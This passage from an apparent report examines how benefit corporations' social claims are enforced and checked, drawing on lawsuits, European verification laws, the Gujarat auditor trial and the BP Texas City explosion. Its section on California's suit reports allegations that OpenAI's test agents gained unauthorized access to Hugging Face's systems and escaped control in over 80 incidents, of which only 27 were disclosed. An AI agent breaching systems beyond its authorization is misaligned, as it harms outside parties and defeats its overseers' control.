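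This is an inference, since the study is about investment, not lawsuits. There is also some evidence against it. Most PBCs in the sample were in consumer industries, and these received larger investments on average than the others. Dorff and colleagues say this fits the suspicion that companies use the form for public relations, though they consider other explanations. Either way, an investor in a consumer brand could lose money if customers stop believing in the brand's mission, and might therefore press the company to report honestly. The investor would probably do so in a board meeting, where outsiders wouldn't hear about it.

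Large private AI developers are even harder for investors to police. Few people can afford 2 percent of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and those who own that much may have commercial ties to the company or a strong interest in its growth. A small investor who bought shares because of the company's stated mission could not sue over the balancing duty unless enough other shareholders joined the suit.

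Some companies strengthen these rights in their charters. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compares the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded, excluding shell companies set up to make acquisitions, with those of ordinary listed companies of similar size and age. Some of the PBCs had several provisions that reinforced their commitment to a cause, some had none, and most were in between. In Delaware, for example, a charter could make neglect of the public benefit a breach of the directors' duty of loyalty.

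PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have these provisions. The study suggests that weak charters may reflect lawyers' inexperience, and concludes that regulators should be slow to tighten the rules while practice is still developing. Inexperience is a plausible explanation, but a company that cares about its mission may also be more likely to hire a specialist firm. If so, more experienced lawyers would do little for companies that are happy with a weak charter. With only 19 PBCs, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart.

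### Claims under consumer law

The restrictions on benefit enforcement proceedings do not protect a company from other kinds of lawsuits. Benefit corporations are still subject to consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving their customers.

Suppose a coffee company prints on its packets that it pays every farmer at least $3 a pound, but it pays $2. A customer who paid extra for that coffee may be able to sue for the money back without owning a share. The company might object that the complaint is really about its failure to help farmers, and that only a shareholder can sue over that. The customer could answer that the complaint is about a false statement on a packet, and would be the same against an ordinary corporation.

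The legal claim is much harder to win if the packet says only that the company "cares about farmers". Courts usually treat such language as sales talk that no sensible buyer takes as fact, so the vaguest ethical statements are the easiest to make and the hardest to challenge.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases on the public's behalf, and in 2026 several sued OpenAI. Florida's suit, filed in June, alleged that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). On October 14, eight more states announced suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. These suits are better understood as one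 coordinated effort than as eight independent decisions.

Those eight suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children. California's suit is closer to catastrophic risk because it concerns how OpenAI tests and supervises its most capable models.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, on November 16, 2026. He and Delaware's attorney general had negotiated commitments from OpenAI in 2025. The lawsuit follows a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

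The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two laws, neither of which is about benefit corporations. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

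The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. This claim concerns OpenAI's conduct and doesn't depend on anything the company said. California could fail to prove that a statement was misleading and still win on nuisance. However, it is far from certain that a court will accept that testing AI models can be a nuisance.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

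The size of that penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted every person who received a misleading statement, and a million people had, the total would be $5 billion. Court orders about testing could affect the company more than either penalty.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with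 the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

The case is at a very early stage. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December there were no reports of a ruling, a hearing or a formal answer from OpenAI in court, so the complaint's claims about the company's conduct are still allegations.

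One of those allegations shows that a public official can obtain information that the reader of a benefit report can't. The state says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that, despite its subpoena power, OpenAI mostly handed over public material and redacted documents. A stockholder who receives a PBC's statement has no such power, so has little chance of learning that a figure is incomplete.

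### False statements and weak assessments

California's complaint challenges statements that a court can check against the facts. If a company says it monitors every test but doesn't, someone can prove the statement false. But a nearly useless benefit report may contain no statement that anyone could prove false.

An AI developer's board could adopt the objective of advancing safety research and measure progress by the number of papers the company publishes. If the company published 12 papers against a target of 10, it could report the figure to its stockholders and call the year a success, even if its statement omitted several serious security failures from the same year. The number would be accurate, and the claim of success would be the board's opinion about its own objective. Stockholders with 2 percent of the shares could challenge the choice of objective as a breach of the balancing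 duty, but they would have to overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

The two can overlap, because a true statement can mislead through what it omits. If a developer had 80 incidents, "We had 27 incidents" is false. "Here are 27 incidents that we investigated" may be true, but a court could still find it deceptive if readers would naturally take it for the full list. The developer with 12 papers would face more legal risk if it had called them proof that its models were secure.

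Who can challenge a false benefit statement also depends on who receives it. Consumer law mainly covers what a company tells its customers and the public, and Delaware lets a PBC send its statement to stockholders alone. Stockholders misled by a false statement might have a claim under securities law, but they would first have to discover that it was false. Publishing the statement exposes the company to many more possible challengers, including state attorneys general, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against publishing.

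The same lawyer has a reason to advise against precision. A developer that publishes an incorrect figure for the share of its tests it monitors can be proved wrong, but a claim that it "takes safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. Unless another law, such as the new state statutes on AI safety, requires specific disclosures, a company can reduce its legal risk by saying less.

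## Whether outside checking changes what companies report

Outside checking can make companies' reports much more accurate, at least when the checkers don't depend on the companies they check. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors made far fewer false reports once the plants they audited could no longer choose or pay them. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial on benefit reports. France, Italy and Britain give outsiders some part in benefit reporting, but adverse findings are rare.

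### Three European laws

| | France | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Mission-led company (*société à mission*), since 2019 | Benefit corporation (*società benefit*), since 2016 | Community interest company, since 2005 |
| What the outsider does | An accredited verifier gives an opinion on whether the company met its objectives | An outside body writes the standard, and the company rates itself | A regulator approves the company's purpose and receives its yearly report |
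| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company | The state |
| Possible sanction | A court can order the company to stop using the title | The competition authority can act against it for misleading the public | The regulator can investigate it and transfer its property to a trustee |

A French company becomes mission-led by writing a purpose and one or more social and environmental objectives into its articles. The objectives must be precise enough to evaluate, according to Service-Public.fr's *Business-to-Mission Status*, a government guide. A mission committee monitors progress and reports every year. *Sociétés à mission* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain, 2025) found that these committees don't represent the company's stakeholders, but that they question whether managers' decisions fit the objectives as well as reviewing performance.

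An independent verifier then checks the company every two to three years, according to Communauté des Entreprises à Mission's *Le premier baromètre des sociétés à mission*. Under rules published by the Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, the verifier can visit the company's sites and must prove its accreditation, describe what it examined and any difficulties it had, and give reasons for its conclusion on each objective. If it concludes that the company has not met an objective, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to stop the company from calling itself mission-led. American benefit corporation laws don't give customers and neighbors this right.

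The accounting firm KPMG (2023) studied 50 French mission-led companies and found that 56 percent of their reports did not include the verifier's opinion. KPMG treats this as poor compliance with a duty to publish the opinion, though some of the companies may not have reached their first check yet.

Two opinions on the year 2025 show how verifiers handle a doubtful result. In CVE's *Avis de vérification* (2026), the verifier found that CVE, a renewable energy producer, had missed a target but judged that, given the circumstances, it had still respected the objective. In Châteauform's *Avis de vérification* (2026), the verifier could not reach a conclusion on one of three objectives but found that the company met every condition for keeping its title.

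Neither decision is necessarily lenient, since a company can miss a target through bad luck. Both opinions record a problem, which most of the Italian reports in *Organizations with Impact* did not do. But the opinions suggest that a company can fall short in some respect without risking its status. They follow the same template and may come from the same verifier, so they are weak evidence about French practice in general. There seem to be no published cases of a court taking the title away.

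Verification also can't make up for unambitious objectives. The consultancy Utopies (2023) analyzed about thirty mission reports, which averaged 37 pages. About 40 percent of those pages dealt with progress on the objectives in the companies' articles. Many of the targets covered only one year, and the reports mostly described past work. A verifier can confirm that a company met its target even if the target shows little about the benefit, as with the water filters in the earlier example.

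It is unclear how much the French system has changed companies' behavior. *Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, a newsletter announcing a review of the law's first five years, says this is impossible to study seriously and looks instead at whether companies publish their verifiers' opinions.

### Italy's competition authority

Italian law relies on self-assessment, as the Model does, but adds a public enforcer. A benefit corporation that does not pursue its common benefit is subject to the rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices, which Italy's competition authority enforces. In principle this is stronger than the American consumer law described earlier, because neglecting the benefit can itself count as misleading people, even if the company has never published a false figure.

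In practice the threat seems weak. Parliament gave the authority this job without extra money, and there are no well-known decisions against a company for neglecting its common benefit. Most of the companies in *Organizations with Impact* had no report online despite the threat. The authority would also find it hard to prove neglect from reports that are mostly narrative.

### Britain's regulator

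Britain is much better at getting companies to file. The *Community interest company reports* section of a 2004 act requires directors to deliver a yearly report to the registrar of companies, who forwards it to a special regulator. Anyone can read the report on the public register.

The CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) provides figures for a rough estimate of the filing rate, which it does not state. There were 37,081 community interest companies in March 2025, and the regulator had received 23,202 reports over the previous twelve months, which is 63 percent. That is too low, because a new company usually has 21 months to file its first accounts and the accompanying report, so some of those companies had no report due yet. Dividing instead by the 28,878 companies in the regulator's report for 2022–23 gives 80 percent. This estimate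 is still rough because it counts companies that had since dissolved, which lowers it, and reports from newer companies, which raises it.

Whichever figure is most accurate, it is many times the 8 percent that Murray found in four American states. The regulator also spent only £380,212 in 2024–25, about £10 per company, and its fee income more than covered this.

However, filing a report doesn't mean that anyone reads it critically. The regulator's guidance, *Form CIC34 community interest company report*, tells companies that their report "does not have to be especially detailed". In Companies House's *An introduction to community interest companies* (2023), a member of the regulator's staff described an upcoming project to make sure that reports reflect companies' objectives, so staff probably hadn't been checking this systematically throughout the regime's first 18 years.

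The regulator received 36 complaints in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigations. According to *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026), earlier annual reports contain similar statements. The regulator is also the chief executive of Companies House, which registers all British companies, and has nine colleagues working part-time on these cases. The government plans to merge the regulator's office into Companies House.

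Other bodies have found wrongdoing at community interest companies. Preston reports that a court fined Inside Success Union for collecting money on the street without a license. Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026) reports that the Fundraising Regulator found that Atoma Union and Youth Works Union had also collected without the right licenses and had put undue pressure on donors. The Fundraising Regulator received 73 complaints about community interest companies in the year to August 2025, about twice as many as the office created to oversee them. Preston says this is because the public doesn't know the office exists.

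None of these cases was about a misleading report. The number of companies that lose their status for failing to report is also unclear. In 2024–25, 3,832 community interest companies dissolved, but the regulator's figures don't separate those whose owners closed them from those the registrar struck off for not filing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The three European systems can't show how checking changes a report, because nobody knows what the same companies would have written without it. The Gujarat trial randomly assigned plants to stricter checks, so it can measure the effect.

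Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

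Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, and they reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

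| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | A second team repeated 20 percent of readings without warning the plant |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy |

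Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers scored each auditor by the gap between the auditor's readings and the rechecks, using a common scale for all pollutants. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

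Near the end of the trial, the teams also rechecked a sample of plants still audited under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the rechecks were above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the rechecks fell in that range. They apparently invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

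Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings across all pollutants were within the legal limit, but rechecks found that only 56 percent were. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. It did not end false reporting, though, as auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

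Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had been assigned and paid independently, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

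The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly the worst polluters, and many of them remained over the limit.

The regulator's record of penalties explains this well. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power and water in under 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. An accurate audit was therefore much riskier for a plant far over the limit than for one slightly over it.

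Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions, and that auditors and recheckers might have started to collude if the trial had lasted longer than two years.

### A company that picks its own assessor

French companies choose their own verifiers, just as companies in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. Accreditation helps to show that a verifier is competent, but Gujarat's auditors needed certification too. False reporting was still widespread there, even though repeat audits were limited and auditors could be struck off.

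The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the fee had risen without rechecks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If there had been rechecks but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. Assigning auditors at random would have achieved little if the fee didn't cover the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

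A company that wanted a more credible assessment could voluntarily copy much of this design. It could pay a fixed fee into a fund, let someone else choose the assessor from a qualified list, and allow a second assessor to repeat part of the work without notice. These terms would make both B Lab's new outside auditors and the assessors that AI developers invite in more convincing. The assignments might need to be longer than in Gujarat, since Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor needs time to learn how a complicated business works.

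The main objection is that Gujarat's audit market consisted of a few dozen small firms, while a large, well-known assessor has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors in concentrated markets a better incentive to be accurate, but they add that American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few large agencies dominated credit rating and took payment from the companies whose securities they rated.

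### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Independent assessors can also disagree honestly. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared ratings from six agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope**, or which topics an agency considers, accounted for 38 percent. One agency might include lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out.
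- **Measurement**, or how an agency judges a topic, accounted for 56 percent. One might score labor practices by whether the company has a written policy, and another by how many workers leave each year.
- **Weight**, or how much each topic counts toward the total, accounted for only 6 percent.

The Model lets a company choose its third-party standard. If standards differ as much as these ratings do, a company can report a flattering result without lying by choosing a standard that suits it. Agreeing on a list of topics would help, but more than half of the disagreement in this study came from how the agencies measured each topic. Horton's federal form would therefore have to specify the measurement method as well as the question.

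Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. If one assessor gives a company good marks for its treatment of workers, its environmental record and its governance, those marks may partly reflect a single favorable impression.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every rating agency use the same method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate and would discourage research into better ones. They argue that existing scores contain some useful information, especially about stock returns, but a score that predicts returns doesn't necessarily show that a company benefits anyone. Their warning about manipulation also applies less to basic facts such as water use than to overall ratings, so regulators could standardize how companies report such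 facts and leave assessors free to interpret them.

### Disclosing the less damaging figures

A company that publishes only the numbers that look good can mislead even an assessor who checks every one of them. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou studied this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries.

The researchers measured selective disclosure by comparing the share of relevant environmental figures a company published with the share of its environmental damage those figures covered. Suppose carbon emissions cause 70 percent of a company's damage, water use 20 percent, waste 8 percent and paper 2 percent. If the company publishes everything except its carbon emissions, it has disclosed three of four figures, or 75 percent, but those three cover only 30 percent of the damage. The 45-point gap measures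 how much the number of published figures overstates the company's openness.

The most damaging companies were less likely than others to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger global norms. This is probably because campaigners and journalists watch the worst polluters closely and notice when an important figure is missing.

The study did not assign scrutiny at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial, and its data are nearly two decades old. If scrutiny does explain the pattern, small benefit corporations can more freely choose flattering figures, because hardly anyone is watching them. Large AI developers get plenty of attention, but outsiders can notice a missing figure only if they know it should exist. Everyone knows that a power station emits carbon, but far fewer people would know that a developer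 had run a particular safety test and left out the result.

A verifier can reduce this problem if its job includes checking for omissions. The French verifier must give a conclusion on every objective in the company's articles, so the company can't skip one that went badly. The company can still leave a subject out of its articles.

### What an instrument can and can't settle

The Gujarat design worked partly because a second team could repeat a reading at the same outlet and expect a similar result. A large gap between the two readings was good evidence that the auditor had made a mistake or lied. Emissions, injury rates and wages can also be checked this way, as can some claims about social benefit. For instance, a second assessor could check how many of ArtLifting's artists had found homes.

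It would be harder to recheck whether ArtLifting was the reason they found homes. Two careful, honest assessors could reach different answers because they used different comparison groups. Paying assessors a bonus for agreeing with the recheck would then encourage them to guess what the rechecker would write. In a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) similarly argues that sustainability rating agencies will keep disagreeing because their ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas a credit rating can be tested against whether the borrower repaid.

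An outside assessor could count security incidents, confirm that an AI developer ran the tests it described, or rerun a test for dangerous capabilities and compare the results. Assigning assessors at random and rechecking their work would probably make reports on those things more honest. But no instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and an assessor who judged that chance to be low could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

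## Why impact measures can miss rare disasters

A company that has never had a disaster may be safe or just lucky, and a few years without one do little to show which. Benefit reports seldom help, because they mostly count things that happen often. In March 2005, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, praised their safety record days before an explosion killed 15 people there. Figures on the state of the plant's safeguards were a better indicator of the danger, but such figures can also be misleading.

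### What a clean record can show

If the chance of a disaster is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly risk of disaster | Chance of five clean years | Chance of ten clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.5 percent | 99.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 95.1 percent | 90.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 59.0 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 26 percent | 22.2 percent | 4.9 percent |
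| 45 percent | 5.0 percent | 0.3 percent |

Statisticians commonly rule out a level of risk if it would produce a disaster-free record of the same length less than 5 percent of the time. After five years without a disaster, they can therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 45 percent, and after ten years, only those above about 26 percent. A company would need 299 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly risk of 1 percent.

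Years without a disaster are also poor evidence for choosing between two low risks. Five such years are only about 1.05 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as they are if it is 1 percent. Someone who at first thought the two risks equally likely would then be 51 percent confident in the lower one. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely in any year under the higher risk, but that evidence would come only after the harm.

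Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Equipment wears out and companies launch new products, so the risk may be higher now than it was during the years without an accident. Success can also make people careless. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined BP's five American refineries after the explosion and warned that time without an accident can contribute to "a dangerous and growing sense of complacency".

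Pooling the records of many companies helps in estimating the risk of rare disasters. If 100 similar plants each went five years without a disaster, their combined 500 years would rule out yearly risks above about 0.6 percent. But this works only if the plants are similar and don't share a single cause of failure, and it can't help much with a risk that only a handful of companies create.

### How a total can rise while the danger grows

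A board that picks its own measures has good reason to prefer things that happen often, such as meals served or seedlings planted. These produce a new number every year, and the number usually responds to effort. When a disaster doesn't happen, the board has nothing to count. Even the better reports, which measure effects as well as activities, tend to cover effects on people the company can find and ask.

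Suppose a chemical company pays for 10,000 free health checks a year, which save five lives. Each year, its plant also has a 0.1 percent chance of a leak that would kill 2,000 people, which averages two deaths a year. The company then cuts maintenance and spends the money on another 2,000 health checks. It now saves six lives a year, but the yearly chance of a leak rises to 1 percent, which averages 20 deaths a year.

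The company's benefit report would accurately show 20 percent more health checks and 20 percent more lives saved. In 99 years out of 100, no leak would occur to cast doubt on those figures. On average, though, the company would have gone from a net three lives saved to a net 14 lives lost.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

The company in that example might have made an honest mistake, but rewards can push managers in the same direction. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easy to measure and others not. In the main version of the model, the worker minds the total effort but not how it is split among tasks. A reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the others.

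For example, suppose a plant manager on a fixed salary spends ten hours a week on safety, five preventing falls and five checking pipes. Preventing falls soon lowers the injury figures, but nothing measures the condition of the pipes. The owner then adds a bonus for reducing injuries. The manager now spends twelve hours a week on safety, all of them preventing falls, so measured safety improves while nobody checks the pipes.

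Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. A fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of one task exists. They compare this to critics' argument that teachers paid by their students' test scores would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The model probably overstates the problem for managers who care about the pipes anyway, perhaps because they work next to them.

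Employers can also give the two kinds of task to different people, so that rewarding one doesn't draw effort away from the other. BP had partly done this at Texas City.

### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report on the accident, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm didn't sound. Liquid overflowed from the tower and shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The blast and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

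Managers watched the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, more closely than any other safety figure. It was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003–04, which based 10 percent of the bonus on safety and 50 percent on cost. In July 2004, managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever".

An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents that hurt one person at a time, such as slips and falls. It says very little about process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP's version of the rate did include deaths, but it gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury. Other figures from the refinery were much less reassuring:

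| Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Near misses reported | 701 | 1,292 | 1,801 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety actions closed (target 90 percent) | 95 percent | – | 79 percent |

The last row fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model well. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the closure rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Other things were also going wrong at the refinery, so one before-and-after comparison can't prove that the change caused the drop.

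The refinery also had a separate process safety group, with a manager and four coordinators. The group tracked several of the right figures, but these didn't count toward bonuses or the plant's performance contract. Giving process safety its own team achieved little because the people who controlled budgets were judged on other figures.

BP had warnings. A refinery business plan dated March 15, 2005, predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". Senior executives had considered intervening further but decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

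The reports those executives received had the same weakness as many benefit reports. One for 2004, sent to the chief executive, described "real advancements" in safety performance across BP's refining and marketing business but didn't mention that year's three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City. The Baker Panel also found that staff combined the refineries' figures as they sent them up the management chain, which made it harder to see that one site was getting worse.

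The explosion shows that a plant in very poor condition can have an excellent injury rate. One case can't show that a low rate predicts disaster, since many refineries have presumably had low rates and no explosion. The Baker Panel thought this reliance on injury rates was common in the industry. BP had less excuse than most, because British investigators had criticized it for the same mistake after three incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000.

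### What the investigators recommended

Both investigations called for lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as leaks and fires. Leading indicators, such as the share of alarms that staff have tested on time, measure the state of the safeguards before an accident.

The Baker Panel proposed a temporary index as a lagging indicator that BP could start using within six months. It adds up fires, explosions, hazardous releases and the injuries they cause, counts each death as ten points, and adjusts for hours worked. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 workers has 10 fires, 9 reportable releases, 3 injuries and 1 death in a year. That makes 32 points, or 8 for every 100 workers. The standard injury rate, which excludes deaths, would be 0.75 for the same events.

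The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to work with the United Steelworkers union on a standard with both leading and lagging indicators for public reporting nationwide. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, had already begun work on common measures in 2006, and it says its definitions became the basis of the API standard, published in April 2010. According to API slides, the Steelworkers and two other unions had withdrawn from the drafting committee in August 2009.

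API's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts indicators into four tiers. The first tier covers more serious releases and the second covers less serious ones. Both use standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. The other two tiers are for internal use, and API lets companies define them. The standard public indicators are therefore lagging ones, while the leading indicators are mostly self-chosen and private, which falls short of what the CSB asked for.

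Plants have good reason to define their own measures, since their safeguards differ, much as benefit corporations' missions do. But figures that each site defines for itself are hard to compare, even within one company. At the end of 2005, BP's Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections and its Carson refinery reported 362. Toledo counted single points on a pipe, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many points.

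The approach has lasted and spread. API (2026) announced a fourth edition of the standard in August, and oil and gas producers have a counterpart that, according to JPT, uses indicators to check the barriers against major incidents. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, quotes an earlier CSB report saying that everyone in the chemical industry should know about the accident.

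### What near misses and tests can add

The clean-years calculation assumes that the only evidence is whether a disaster happened, but companies usually also have evidence from near misses, which are events that could have done harm if circumstances had been slightly different. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so changes in their number are easier to detect. Leaks at Texas City, for example, rose by 208 in two years. If leaks had been occurring independently at a steady rate, chance would typically have changed the yearly count by only 20 or 30.

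The refinery had near misses similar to the eventual accident. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The control system recorded this, but operators didn't report it and managers didn't review the data. Flammable material had also escaped from the same vent system in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

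BP's auditors also found problems. In 2001 and again in 2004, they gave the refinery their most serious grade of finding for overdue inspections and tests. The plant was known to be in trouble before the explosion, which is strong evidence that safety against rare disasters can be measured at least partly.

### When these measures fail

Near misses are useful only if people report them. Between 2000 and 2005, the Carson refinery reported about 36 near misses for each major incident, and Cherry Point reported 1,770. The Baker Panel took such large differences as a sign of under-reporting. The ratios are weak evidence, because Cherry Point had only one major incident in those years, and a second would have halved its figure. The panel's survey is more convincing. At Texas City, 47 percent of operators agreed that workers generally didn't bother to report minor incidents and near misses, compared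 with 18 percent at Cherry Point.

Changes in the number of reported near misses are hard to interpret. At Texas City, the number more than doubled between 2002 and 2004, which could mean that the plant was getting more dangerous, that workers were reporting more, or both. A company that published the number might look less safe just because it had become more open about near misses. Leaks are a somewhat better measure because they are harder to overlook.

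Once a measure becomes a target, people can also improve the number without improving safety. The CSB found a habit of ticking boxes at Texas City. Staff had checked off startup steps they hadn't completed, marked an outdated procedure as current, and signed off on the position of trailers near the vent stack without a proper hazard analysis. All 15 people who died were in or near those trailers. A leading indicator that counted checks marked complete would have made the refinery look safer than it was.

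When a bad number has severe consequences, workers who fear punishment report less, and managers whose bonuses depend on the number have a reason to redefine it. But BP gave process safety figures almost no weight, and managers ignored them. Spot checks by outsiders would help, as they did in Gujarat, but they have to test the equipment as well as the paperwork. BP's own audits typically lasted a week and focused on whether the right systems existed.

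An honest, accurate indicator may still have little connection to the risk of a disaster. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell by 15 percent between 2002 and 2004 while leaks rose by 52 percent, although gaps in the inspection data make that comparison rough. The Baker Panel acknowledged that even a plant with no overdue inspections can have an equipment failure.

Safeguards can also fail together. At Texas City the gauge and the alarm failed on the same day. Suppose operators overfill a tower ten times a year, and its gauge and alarm each fail in one overfill out of 100. If the failures are independent, both devices will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If poor maintenance tends to break them at the same time, it could be closer to once in ten years. Testing each device separately would give the same 1 percent failure rate in both cases.

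Disasters are rare, which makes it hard to find out which indicators predict them by comparing many plants that had one with many that did not. Refinery engineers can partly make up for the lack of data because they know how a leak turns into an explosion. Nobody has comparable experience of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so an AI developer's choice of indicators would depend much more on guesswork.

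## What AI developers formed as public benefit corporations have reported

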